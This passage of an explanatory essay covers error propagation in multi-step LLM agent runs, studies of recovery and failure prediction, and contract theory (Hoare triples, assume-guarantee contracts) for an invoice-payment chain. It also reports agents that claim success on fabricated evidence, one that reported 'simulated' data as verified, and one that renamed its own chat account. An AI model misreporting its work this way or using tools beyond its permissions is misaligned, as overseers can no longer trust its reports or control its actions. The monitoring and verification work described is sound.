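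### Evidence that nobody used

The unused purchase order is typical. In 88% of the failed runs where Wang and colleagues found contradicting evidence, no agent acted on it. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs the evidence was already there when the error entered.

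The 88% probably overstates how often agents ignore evidence in general. Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their sample excludes any agents that used the evidence and succeeded.

The study by Zhao and colleagues is more informative here because it includes successful runs. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, so a shortage of signals can't explain why some runs failed and others succeeded. But agents responded to at least one signal before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. The difference in responses is partly circular, since a run with a serious error can hardly succeed unless the agent does something about it.

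Agents also hide errors. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point where the run could no longer be recovered. An agent's report that it has finished is therefore weak evidence that it has, especially late in a run.

### After the first mistake

Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which Rahman and colleagues found a first mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. Software-engineering agents failed to notice about three quarters of their first mistakes, but a failing test or an error message often exposed the problem, and a passing test confirmed the repair. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but usually stayed stuck.

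Within each field, noticing the mistake made almost no difference to whether agents recovered. In computer use, agents recovered in 18% of the runs where they noticed it and 16% of those where they didn't, and in software the two rates were equal. Two language models judged whether an agent had noticed. Tests could plausibly explain the gap between the fields, but the tasks also differ in other ways. Rahman and colleagues call these recovery results directional because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study.

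Recovery rates also depend heavily on what counts as a mistake. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. On similar command-line tasks, Rahman and colleagues found a mistake in only 23% of solved runs, because they counted only steps that led away from every workable path.

In 84.1% of failed runs in software and computer use, the last step looked correct (the same paper also gives 83.5%), so someone who inspects only the end of a run will miss most failures. This happens because most steps in a bad run are correct. Computer-use runs with at least one mistake had on average 7.5 wrong steps out of roughly 35, so a step picked at random would look correct about 78% of the time. In the payment run, all five steps after the first handled their input correctly.

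### A model with two states

Rahman and colleagues also measured how often a step is wrong after a correct step (*a*) and after a wrong step (*b*). These two rates are enough for a simple model in which the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the previous step was correct.

If the first step has the same error risk *a* as a step after a correct one, a run of *n* steps has no errors with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. In software engineering, where *a* is 3.0% and the average run is 28 steps, that probability is 0.97²⁸, or about 0.43. In computer use, where *a* is 5.3% and the average run is 33 steps, it is 0.947³³, or about 0.17.

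As with *p*ⁿ, what happens after a mistake does not affect the result, so *b* does not appear in the formula. Persistence, the tendency of mistakes to follow mistakes, affects only the steps after the mistake.

Let *w* be the share of steps that are wrong over a long run. A step is wrong with probability *b* after a wrong step and *a* after a correct one, so *w* = *wb* + (1 − *w*)*a*. Solving for *w* gives *a* / (1 − *b* + *a*), which is about 4.8% in software and 11.2% in computer use. Without persistence, *b* would equal *a* and the shares would be 3.0% and 5.3%.

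| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step (*a*) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step (*b*) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average unbroken stretch of wrong steps, 1 / (1 − *b*) | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Share of wrong steps, model | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of wrong steps, data | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Error-free runs, model | 43% | 17% |
| Error-free runs, data | 54% | 55% |

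The model predicts the share of wrong steps nearly correctly, but this is weak evidence for it, because almost any set of long runs with these two rates would have about that share. The share of error-free runs is a better test, and the model's prediction of it for computer use is far off. Part of the gap arises because runs differ in length and short ones are more often error-free. But the model would predict 55% error-free runs only if runs were about 11 steps long, and the typical run was more than twice that length.

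The mistakes must therefore be concentrated in some of the computer-use runs, as they were in the invoice batches with Continental notation. More than half of the runs had none, and the rest had several each.

### Whether one mistake causes the next

In computer use, a step was 11 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one, and in software the ratio was almost 14. Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors cascade. Later steps inheriting a wrong value would produce this pattern, as would the model imitating its own mistakes, both described earlier. But the pattern could also appear if some tasks, or some parts of a task, are harder than others. If an agent misreads three invoices in a row, the first mistake may have caused the other two, or all three invoices may have been hard to read.

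Mistakes can seem to cause more mistakes even when none do, because some runs are harder than others. Suppose that half of all steps belong to easy runs with no mistakes, and the other half to hard runs in which every step has a 22% chance of being wrong, whatever came before it. (This is roughly how the wrong steps in computer use divide between clean and flawed runs.) Since wrong steps occur only in hard runs, the step after a wrong one is wrong 22% of the time, while the step after a correct one is wrong only about 10% of the time.

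The real contrast, 58.1% against 5.3%, is much larger. If each run had its own constant risk, differences between runs could fully explain this contrast only if some runs had a risk of about 58% or more per step. Hard stretches within a run could produce the same contrast without any runs having a constant risk that high.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how pooling attempts across tasks can mislead. One agent solved a first programming task in nine of ten attempts and a second in one of ten. A predictor that scores each attempt by its task's failure rate alone ranks a failed attempt as more likely to fail than a successful one 90% of the time. Among attempts at the same task, it does no better than chance.

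Published predictors that monitor a running agent often score between 0.85 and 0.94 on this measure, where 0.5 is chance. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts at the same task by the same model, monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 early in the run, though they improved later. Either the start of a run has little bearing on how it ends, or the monitors can't yet detect the mistakes that matter. Rahman and colleagues' rates also pool different tasks, so task difficulty could account for some of the persistence.

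At first sight, the HORIZON benchmark seems to provide evidence against errors accumulating. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*) built it by making tasks longer in controlled steps. Success fell steeply in all four fields they tested. With a simulated pair of robot arms, for example, the success rate of GPT-5 variants fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 7% on the longest. A language model then sorted the 1,995 failed runs into seven categories. Planning errors were the most common. The model classified only 0.1% of the failures in operating-system tasks as accumulated errors, and none in the other fields.

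Errors may still accumulate often. HORIZON's rule for labelling example runs favours the nearest cause at the point where the run turns bad. If the model judge worked similarly, it would have labelled an early planning error as planning even if that error spoiled twenty later steps. The robot tasks also required the agent to write its whole plan before anything moved, so it is unsurprising that 95% of the failures there were planning errors. The categories are useful for deciding what to improve in an agent, but they are a poor measure of how much an error affects later steps.

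Experiments can distinguish errors caused by an earlier mistake from errors caused by a hard task, because they keep the task the same and change only the mistake. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Errors Become Memories*, using 144 conversations and two small models with long-term memory. They replaced one answer with either a correct or a wrong version, worded as similarly as possible. The wrong version caused later errors. Its influence generally faded as the conversation went on, but lasted longer when the error had entered the memory. Sometimes the error disappeared from ordinary answers but came back when someone asked about it directly.

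Restoring the memory removed 70% of the remaining error, while repairing only the follow-up questions removed 28%. This is good evidence that stored state carries errors forward, so the table for a failed run has a row for it. But the experiment used conversations, not agents doing tasks, so it can't show how much of the error that persists in agent runs is due to stored state.

The experiment closest to a real chain is in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026). Small models did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and handling product recalls, and their failed runs averaged 66 steps. For each of 62 failures, a stronger model chose one step and proposed a different action. Five times per failure, the software restored the exact state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue. It did the same with the agent's original action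 as a placebo, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help.

With the best of the 13 models that proposed changes, the success rate was 51.3 percentage points higher than with the placebo, so one action can decide the outcome of a long run. The figure doesn't apply to failures in general, because Canale and Soulis selected failures that recurred and left out runs that hit the step limit. The new action also doesn't necessarily correct the first mistake. It may just show the agent a document it had overlooked.

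A builder who corrects the earliest wrong value and reruns the later steps can add the same placebo by also rerunning them without the correction. For the payment run, the builder would restore the state after step one in a test environment and run the later steps five times with 1.25 changed to 1,250.00, then five times with 1.25 left in place. Later errors that appear only in the runs with 1.25 are caused by it. If a mix-up between two suppliers at step two is just as common in both sets of runs, it has a different cause.

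## Stating what each step assumes and what it guarantees

Rerunning a chain can show which step caused an error, but only after a run has failed. A builder can find some faults earlier by writing down what each step needs and delivers, then checking whether the earlier steps deliver what each step needs.

In today's notation, Hoare's description of a piece of program is a triple, {*P*} *S* {*Q*}: if *P* is true before *S* runs, *Q* will be true when *S* finishes. The first two steps of the payment run might have these triples:

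- {every invoice is legible} read the invoices {every amount in the table equals the amount on its invoice}
- {every amount in the table equals the amount on its invoice} normalise the table {every row has the right amount, currency and registered name}

The first triple ends with the condition that starts the second, so Hoare's rule of sequence can join them. If {*P*} *S* {*Q*} and {*Q*} *T* {*R*}, then {*P*} *S*; *T* {*R*}, where *S*; *T* means *S* followed by *T*. In the example, if the invoices are legible, the two steps together produce a correct normalised table. Applying the rule four more times would cover all six steps.

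One step's guarantee rarely matches the next step's assumption word for word, but Hoare's rules of consequence let a builder replace the guarantee, *Q*, with anything that follows from it. If step one delivers amounts correct to the cent, a later step that needs them correct to the euro can use them.

A triple says nothing about a program that never finishes. An agent that waits forever for a colleague's reply therefore satisfies every triple.

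### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A triple covers only the start and end of a step, but an agent also sends messages and changes files along the way, and other agents may change its environment. The contracts of Benveniste et al. can describe a whole behaviour, which is a complete record of one run, including its inputs, actions and outputs. A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is the set of behaviours in which the assumption holds and *G* is the set in which the guarantee holds.

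Let *A* be the set of behaviours that meet a step's assumptions, *G* the set that meet its guarantees, and *M* the set the step can produce. The step satisfies its contract if every behaviour in *M* is in *G* or outside *A*. In symbols, *M* ⊆ *G* ∪ ¬*A*, where ¬*A* is everything outside *A*.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Does the behaviour satisfy the contract? |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes |
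| True | False | No |
| False | True | Yes |
| False | False | Yes |

A single test in which a step's assumption holds but its guarantee fails shows that the step violates its contract. Passing tests can't prove that the step satisfies its contract, so *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) treats testing only as a way to disprove it.

A builder needs four more terms from the theory. In the formulas, ∩ means "and", and ∅ is the empty set. The formulas for refinement and composition assume that *G* already includes every behaviour outside *A*. Adding those behaviours to *G* doesn't change which steps satisfy the contract.

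| Term | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | *G* ∪ ¬*A* ≠ ∅ | At least one behaviour satisfies the contract. |
| Compatible | *A* ≠ ∅ | Some surroundings satisfy the assumption. |
| *C*′ refines *C* | *A* ⊆ *A*′ and *G*′ ⊆ *G* | *C*′ assumes no more than *C* and guarantees no less. |
| Composition of *C*₁ and *C*₂ | *G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂, *A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂) | Both guarantees hold, as long as the surroundings supply whatever the two steps don't supply to each other. |

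A formally consistent contract can still be impossible to keep for some inputs. Suppose step three guarantees to find the purchase order for every invoice. Electricity bills have no purchase order, so the step can't keep this guarantee for them. The contract is formally consistent because it can be satisfied when every invoice has a purchase order, but the step can't choose which invoices it receives. A builder should therefore check that every input the assumption allows has at least one output the guarantee allows. Here, electricity bills have no allowed output, and an agent required to name an order may make one up. The contract should let step three move such invoices to a list of exceptions.

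A builder can safely replace one step with another if the new step's contract refines the old one. Suppose the old model reads only printed invoices, and a new model also reads handwritten ones but rounds amounts to whole euros. The new model assumes less, which is good, but it also guarantees less. Its contract therefore does not refine the old one, and a later step may fail even if the new model makes fewer mistakes overall. A model that read both kinds of invoice exactly would be a safe replacement, and no other step would need a new contract.

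Composition is the least obvious of the four. Each step is part of the other's surroundings and may supply what the other needs, so the joint assumption of two steps can be weaker than both assumptions combined. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) defines it as the behaviours that meet both assumptions, plus every behaviour in which at least one of the guarantees fails. Adding these behaviours is harmless because they never occur while both steps satisfy their contracts.

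For example, in any run of steps one and two with legible invoices, both steps' assumptions hold if the table is right. If the table is wrong, step one has broken its guarantee. The joint assumption covers both cases, so the two steps together need only legible invoices from outside.

The same paper proves that if each of two steps satisfies its own contract, the pair satisfies the composed contract. A builder can therefore check the steps one at a time. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) later formalised the theory in Coq, a program that checks proofs.

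### How one error voids the later guarantees

A behaviour satisfies the contract whenever the assumption is false, as shown in the third and fourth rows of the truth table above. Kastenbaum and colleagues point out that the contract then guarantees nothing. This is the definition's most important consequence for a chain of agents.

Here are contracts for the whole payment run, with the result for the invoice that step one misread as 1.25 euros.

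| Step | Assumption | Guarantee | Assumption true? | Guarantee true? | Contract satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Every invoice is legible. | Every amount in the table equals the amount on its invoice. | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Normalise | Every amount in the table equals the amount on its invoice. | Every row has the right amount, currency and registered name. | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Match | Every row has the right amount, currency and registered name. | Every row has the right purchase order. | No | Yes | Yes |
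| 4. Flag | Every row has the right amount and purchase order. | Every invoice that bills more than its order has a flag. | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Write file | Every row without a flag shows what the company owes. | Every line in the file pays what the company owes. | No | No | Yes |
| 6. Submit | Every line in the file pays what the company owes. | Every supplier receives what the company owes. | No | No | Yes |

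Five of the six steps satisfy their contracts, but the supplier still receives 1.25 euros. A monitor that raised an alarm only when a step broke its contract could catch the error only at step one, because the later steps all satisfy their contracts.

A builder might try to avoid this by weakening the guarantees. For example, step five could guarantee only that the file's lines match the table's unflagged rows. That guarantee would hold even with the wrong amount, but it would no longer cover what the company owes.

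The contracts also don't limit the damage when an assumption is false. Step five could then write a line for a million euros and still satisfy its contract, though most agents wouldn't do that.

The word "every" makes matters worse because each assumption then covers the whole table, so one misread invoice makes it false for the other 399. At 99.9% accuracy per invoice, about a third of all runs contain such a mistake. In those runs, step two's guarantees would not apply, even to the invoices that step one read correctly. It is better to write a separate contract for each invoice, requiring its payment line to be right if its row is right. An error then voids the guarantees for one invoice instead of 400. This doesn't work for facts that many invoices share, such as an exchange rate.

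A second remedy is to give a step a fallback contract with a weaker assumption. Benveniste and colleagues illustrate this with a control unit and a monitoring unit, either of which can fail. One contract assumes that the control unit works and specifies the normal output. The other assumes only that the monitoring unit works and guarantees that a particular dangerous output never occurs. The combined contract therefore assumes only that at least one unit works.

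Step five could have a similar fallback, which assumes only that each row has the right purchase order, even if the row's amount is wrong, and guarantees that no line pays more than the order. If step one read "1,250.00" as 125,000, the main contract would no longer apply, but the fallback would still cap the payment at 1,250 euros. It wouldn't help with the 1.25, which is below the cap. Formally, the combination of two contracts for the same step is (*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂, *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂). Kastenbaum and colleagues swap the two operators in their overview, but their Coq code has them right.

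### Checking the links

The contracts fit together only if each step's assumption follows from what comes before it. For step *k*, this link condition is

*A*₀ ∧ *I* ∧ *G*₁ ∧ … ∧ *G*ₖ₋₁ ⇒ *A*ₖ

Here ∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies", *A*₀ is what the whole chain assumes about the outside world, and *I* stands for the invariants, the properties that stay true throughout. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) includes a similar condition in its composition theorem. TLA is a logic for describing how systems change over time. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2024) also requires that, in a system with several agents, the guarantees of all the other agents together imply each agent's assumption.

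A builder can check the links between steps without running anything, by looking for a case where all the earlier guarantees hold but the next assumption is false. The payment contracts have such a case between steps four and five. Step four guarantees a flag on every invoice that bills more than its order, but step five assumes that every unflagged row shows what the company owes.

Suppose a supplier bills a 1,250-euro order in three invoices of 500 euros each. Every invoice is below 1,250 euros, so step four flags none of them. Step five writes three lines, and the company pays 1,500 euros, 250 too much. Every step met its contract, so even a perfect model would have paid the same amount.

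The builder can close the gap by strengthening the earlier step's guarantee or by weakening step five's assumption. The second repair is the weaker one. If step five assumes only that no single invoice exceeds its order, the earlier step's guarantee is enough, but the chain can no longer guarantee that it pays what the company owes.

The stronger repair is to have step four add up everything billed on an order so far and flag the invoice that takes the total above the order's amount. It would flag the third invoice, which brings the total to 1,500. But step four now needs data on invoices from earlier months, so it must also assume that the company's ledger lists every earlier payment on the order. Step six can support that assumption by guaranteeing that it records each payment it submits.

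Even then, the company might pay for goods that never arrived. None of the six steps can rule that out, so the builder has to add a step that checks deliveries or include "the goods have arrived" in *A*₀ and make someone in the warehouse responsible for it. Benveniste et al. see it as a main benefit of contracts that they expose hidden assumptions early and give each a responsible party.

The contracts can also be wrong, particularly if a language model wrote them. On one benchmark reported by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning.

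### What must stay the same

The contracts in the table have another gap. Nearly all the guarantees describe every row, line or amount, so an empty table satisfies them. An agent that read no invoices and returned an empty table would meet step one's guarantee.

An invariant closes this gap by requiring every invoice number to appear exactly once, either in the table or in the list of exceptions. After each step, the two together must contain 400 invoices. The invariant would catch a lost or duplicated row, but not the 1.25.

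Hoare's rule for loops says that if a property is true before the loop starts, and each pass preserves it, it is still true when the loop ends. Such a property is called an invariant. His example divides *x* by *y* by repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder *r* = *x* and a quotient *q* = 0, then subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q* until *r* is smaller than *y*. The invariant is *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*. For 17 divided by 5, *r* and *q* go from 17 and 0 to 12 and 1, then 7 and 2, then 2 and 3, and *r* + *y* × *q* equals 17 every time.

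The same argument works for a chain. If the invoice count is right at the start and each of the six steps preserves it, the count is right at the end. Nobody needs to consider all possible combinations of six steps.

A frame condition states what a step must not change. Step two has to change supplier names, and its frame condition might be that it changes only those names and the currency label. Without a frame condition, a step that matches purchase orders could also round the amounts. It would still meet its guarantee, since every row would have the right purchase order, but step four would compare the wrong figures.

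Frame conditions also keep a guarantee useful several steps later. Step two guarantees that the amounts are right when it finishes, but step four needs them to be right when it starts. The guarantee still holds at step four only if step three doesn't change the amounts. The guarantees in the link condition therefore have to include each step's frame condition.

For ordinary programs, the programming language often enforces part of the frame. Abadi and Lamport's specifications, for example, do not let a component change its own inputs. Hoare's rules assume that evaluating an expression has no side effects, and he warned that in a language that permits them, one would first have to prove their absence. An agent with access to a chat system or a database can cause many side effects. The agent that renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", described earlier, could not have done so if its tools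 had let it send messages but not edit accounts.

Sometimes a step needs something to stay the same only for a while. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes two processes that together compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*. The first process subtracts *b* from *a* whenever *a* is larger, and the second subtracts *a* from *b* whenever *b* is larger. In a more detailed version, the first process copies *b* and subtracts the copy a moment later, which goes wrong if *b* changes in between. The first process therefore has to assume that *b* does not change while *a* is larger. The second process guarantees this because it changes *b* only when *b* is larger.

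The payment run needs the same kind of condition if another agent maintains the suppliers' bank details. Step five copies an account number into the payment file, and step six submits the file later. If the supplier's account changes in between, the money goes to the old one. The other agent therefore has to leave a supplier's account unchanged from the moment step five copies it until the bank accepts the file, but it can still make other updates.

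### When two agents rely on each other

In a simple chain, each step relies only on earlier steps and the outside world, so a builder can check the steps in order. That order doesn't work when agents rely on each other, as when a writer and a reviewer pass a draft back and forth.

Suppose one component guarantees *M*₁ assuming *M*₂, and the other guarantees *M*₂ assuming *M*₁. *A Logical View of Composition* points out that it is unsound in general to conclude from this that both *M*₁ and *M*₂ hold when the components run together.

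Abadi and Lamport give a small example in which the rule leads to a false conclusion. In the payment run, the equivalent would be two agents that must both approve a large payment. Each has a vote that starts at 0, meaning "not approved", and repeatedly sets it to match the other's. If the second agent's vote eventually becomes 1, the first agent will copy it, and the same is true the other way round. Under the rule, this would prove that both agents eventually approve the payment, but both votes actually stay at 0 forever.

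The rule gives the right answer for a different claim about the same two agents, that both votes always stay at 0. Each agent keeps its vote at 0 as long as the other does, and when they run together, both votes do stay at 0.

"Always 0" can fail only if one of the agents changes its vote at a particular moment, and the first to do so would break its guarantee while the other was still keeping its own. "Eventually 1" has no such moment of failure, because at any time the agents might still approve later. Properties that can fail only at a particular moment are called safety properties, and circular reasoning is much easier to justify for them.

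The fix is to require each guarantee to hold slightly longer than the assumption it depends on. In Abadi and Lamport's version, if the assumption has held through time *n*, the guarantee must hold through time *n* + 1. The guarantee must also hold at the start, before the other agent has done anything. It follows by induction that both guarantees hold at every moment. If both have held through time *n*, then each agent's assumption has too, so both guarantees hold through time *n* + 1.

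Abadi and Lamport credit Misra and Chandy with the first theorem they know of that could handle such circularity for safety properties. Stark instead required proofs to avoid it.

A practical way to apply the repair to agents is to set a deadline. Suppose each agent guarantees to approve by noon, assuming that the other does too. Just before noon, neither has missed the deadline, so both assumptions still hold and each agent must have approved when noon comes. Two agents that only copy each other would miss the deadline and break their contracts, so the rule would no longer prove anything false about them. The builder would notice that one agent has to be able to approve first.

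The repair to step four also created a circular dependency from month to month. Step four relies on the ledger that step six wrote last month, and last month's step six relied on last month's step four. This is harmless if the first ledger was correct and each month's run keeps it correct, since every later ledger is then correct by induction. But if the company starts with an incomplete ledger, every later month may inherit the omission.

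Most builders will rarely need the full theorem. By 1994, Abadi and Lamport had applied it only to toy examples, and they thought that breaking a known system into parts, which requires a simpler rule, was enough for most practical purposes. Removing a circular dependency between agents, for example by giving a third step the final decision, is usually easier than proving that it is safe.

### Who broke the contract

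Contracts also help identify which step caused a failure. A step is at fault if its assumption was true and its guarantee was false. If its assumption was already false, the builder has to check the earlier steps. For the 1.25, this traces the error to step one and rules out the other five.

Where the blame falls depends on how the builder wrote the contracts. If step one had assumed that all invoices use English number notation, the invoice from Hamburg would have broken that assumption, and whoever let it into the batch would have been at fault. The supplier would still have received 1.25 euros. Narrowing a step's assumptions reduces the errors attributed to it, but someone else has to handle every case the assumptions exclude.

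Similarly, clearing step four of blame means only that it wasn't required to catch the error. It had the order for 1,250.00 euros, so the builder may want to add that requirement. A requirement to flag unusually small amounts would have to apply even when the table is wrong, so it belongs in a fallback contract.

The order of events matters too. Suppose step six pays a supplier twice on Monday, and on Tuesday the bank rejects a valid file, which the contract assumes it won't do. Over the whole week, the assumption is false, so step six satisfied its contract under the plain definition. Abadi and Lamport's earlier *Composing Specifications* had to deal with this problem because it started from plain implication. Their later rule solves it by requiring the guarantee to last longer than the assumption. Under that rule, step six broke its contract because it paid twice before the bank's failure.

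Tools for agents can still excuse a broken guarantee because an assumption was broken later. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* separates broken assumptions from broken guarantees, but it has this problem when it scores a finished run. Its live monitor would normally have stopped the run when the agent broke its guarantee.

Dewes and Dimitrova add two conditions that keep blame fair. First, no agent may be able to break its own assumption through its choice of output, because it could then release itself from its guarantee. For example, a refund agent's contract shouldn't assume the agent has read the refund policy if the agent itself decides whether to read it. Second, other agents must not be able to break an agent's guarantee. If two agents can edit the payment file, neither can guarantee what the file contains.

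Sometimes no step is at fault. With the three 500-euro invoices, step five started from a false assumption even though every earlier step had kept its guarantee. The mistake was in the contracts, and whoever wrote them has to correct it. This may also explain some of the failed runs described earlier that had no first mistake.

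## Writing contracts for steps carried out by a language model

In the payment run, step one guarantees that every amount in the table equals the amount on its invoice. An ordinary program can't check this directly, because it would have to read the invoices, which is the job the company gave to a language model. The builder must therefore replace the guarantee with conditions that a program, a database or a person can check, and then work out how much of the original guarantee those conditions cover.

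### Four kinds of condition

| Kind of condition | Example from the payment run | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The amount is a number with at most two decimals. | A program that looks only at the output |
| Relation to the input | Every invoice number appears exactly once. | A program that compares the output with the input |
| Outside fact | The supplier's bank account is still open. | A query to a ledger, a register or the bank |
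| Meaning | The goods on the invoice are the goods on the order. | A person or a language model |

Conditions on the form of a step's output are the easiest to check and usually the weakest. For example, *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a code-review agent that must return a summary, a list of issues and a yes or no answer, but a worthless review can include all three.

Ye and Tan's contracts also limit the time and money an agent may use. An agent that never finishes therefore breaks its contract, although it would satisfy any Hoare triple. Ye and Tan cite a case where two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000.

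Conditions that relate a step's output to its input are nearly as easy to check and catch far more errors. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives an example specification in which a customer gets exactly one refund, however often someone repeats a request with the same key. A program can test this by sending the same request five times. The specification also forbids changes to the ledger module, a frame condition that an ordinary ownership check can enforce.

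A contract that depends on outside facts needs a source for them, and that source may not exist. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) treats a first draft of a contract as a list of questions about the available data. If a field is missing or a copy is out of date, the contract's owner can choose another source, narrow the contract or tell the agent when to abstain.

Conditions about meaning are hard to check, because people are slow and model judges make mistakes. But a builder can often reduce the part that needs judgement. Suppose an agent reads amounts from an invoice. The contract can require it to copy each amount exactly as printed, such as "1.250,00", and name the notation, while ordinary code converts the text into a number. A program can then check that the copied text appears on the invoice. The agent can still name the wrong notation or copy a subtotal instead of the total.

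### Contracts for two payment steps

A contract for step one could include a control total, which is the sum of all the amounts printed on the 400 invoices, ignoring currency. The total works as a check even though it isn't an amount anyone owes.

| Part | Condition | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | All 400 invoice files open. | Form |
| Assumption | A person could read the total on each invoice. | Meaning |
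| Assumption | The control total comes from a source other than the agent. | Outside fact |
| Guarantee | Each row has an invoice number, a supplier and an amount with at most two decimals. | Form |
| Guarantee | Every invoice appears exactly once, in the table or in the list of exceptions. | Relation to the input |
| Guarantee | Each row also has the amount as printed, and this text appears on the invoice. | Relation to the input |
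| Guarantee | The amounts in the table and the list of exceptions add up to the control total. | Relation to the input |
| Guarantee | Each amount is the total due, not a subtotal. | Meaning |
| Frame condition | The invoice files stay the same. | Relation to the input |
| Limit | The step ends within an hour, and unread invoices go to the list of exceptions. | Outside fact |

The misread amount passes the check on form, because 1.25 is a number with two decimals, and the count, because the invoice appears exactly once. It fails the check against the control total. If that total is 612,480.00, the table with 1.25 in place of 1,250.00 adds up to only 611,231.25.

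If the agent misread only one invoice, the difference of 1,248.75 can also be used to find the misread row. Misreading the separators divides an amount by 1,000, so the difference is 999 times the wrong amount. Since 1,248.75 divided by 999 is 1.25, the misread row is the one that shows 1.25.

A control total is useful only if it doesn't contain the agent's mistake. The payment file at step five also had a total, but the agent had calculated it from the lines in the file, so it matched them. It would be better to use totals that suppliers send electronically or that a clerk adds up with a calculator. Even a good control total misses errors that cancel out, such as two swapped amounts. A separate total for each supplier makes this less likely, and when one doesn't match, the company has to hold back only that supplier's invoices.

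Without an outside total, the builder can check that the amount before tax and the tax add up to the total on the invoice. Suppose the invoice from Hamburg shows 1.050,42 before tax, 199,58 in tax and a total of 1.250,00. An agent that drops every comma reads these as about 1.05, 19,958 and 1.25. The first two don't add up to the third, so the check would catch the error. But on an invoice with 10.000,00 before tax, 1.900,00 in tax and a total of 11.900,00, the same agent reads 10, 1.90 and 11.90. The check would miss this error because those numbers do add up.

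Step five needs a different kind of contract because it mostly copies. Except for the file format requirement, the contract applies to each row separately.

| Part | Condition | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | A row without a flag shows what the company owes. | Meaning |
| Assumption | The supplier's account stays the same until the bank accepts the file. | Outside fact |
| Guarantee | The file follows the bank's format. | Form |
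| Guarantee | A row without a flag has exactly one line, with the same amount and currency. A flagged row has none. | Relation to the input |
| Guarantee | The account number in the line matches the supplier register. | Outside fact |
| Guarantee | The ledger shows no earlier payment of the invoice. | Outside fact |
| Fallback | If the row has the right purchase order, the line pays no more than the order, even if the row's amount is wrong. | Relation to the input |
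| Frame condition | The table and the supplier register stay the same. | Relation to the input |

None of these guarantees requires judgement, so step five doesn't need a language model. A short program could write the file and would never invent a line. If ordinary software can satisfy the contract, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends using an agent only when its benefits justify its cost and complexity.

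The assumption about what the company owes involves meaning, and step five can't check it. It depends on the earlier steps, so the control total belongs right after step one.

### Contracts over tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes ContrAgent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls. It starts from simple tests of each call, such as whether the agent is calling the refund tool, whether the amount is below a limit and how many calls the agent has made. It combines these tests into rules about order using the temporal logic operators next, eventually, always and until. For example, one rule is that the agent must not issue a refund until it has checked the refund policy.

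ContrAgent turns each rule into a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The refund rule has three states: unchecked, checked and violated. A run starts as unchecked, and a policy check moves it to checked, where refunds are allowed. A refund while the run is unchecked would move it to violated, and nothing can move it back. ContrAgent works out the next state before the tool runs, so it blocks the refund and tells the agent to check the policy first. It could also stop the payment agent from submitting a file before the control total has matched.

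The assumption and the guarantee have separate automata. An assumption may refer only to things the agent doesn't decide, such as tool results, user input and permissions. If the policy service returns invalid data, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption, and the operator knows to look at the service. If the agent exceeds a valid limit, ContrAgent reports a violated guarantee.

The main test used SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures in seven customer-service settings, including a bank and a library. The procedure permits some tasks and forbids others. With an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results were:

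| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Prompting worked worst with long procedures. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting stopped only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent stopped 98%. The share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell to 68%, however, because a contract can't supply the right action when it blocks a wrong one.

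The 98% is probably too optimistic. When the same contracts were applied to recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, they caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs, and 55% of the unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper attributes the misses to rules that the contracts don't cover. False alarms were rare, below 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

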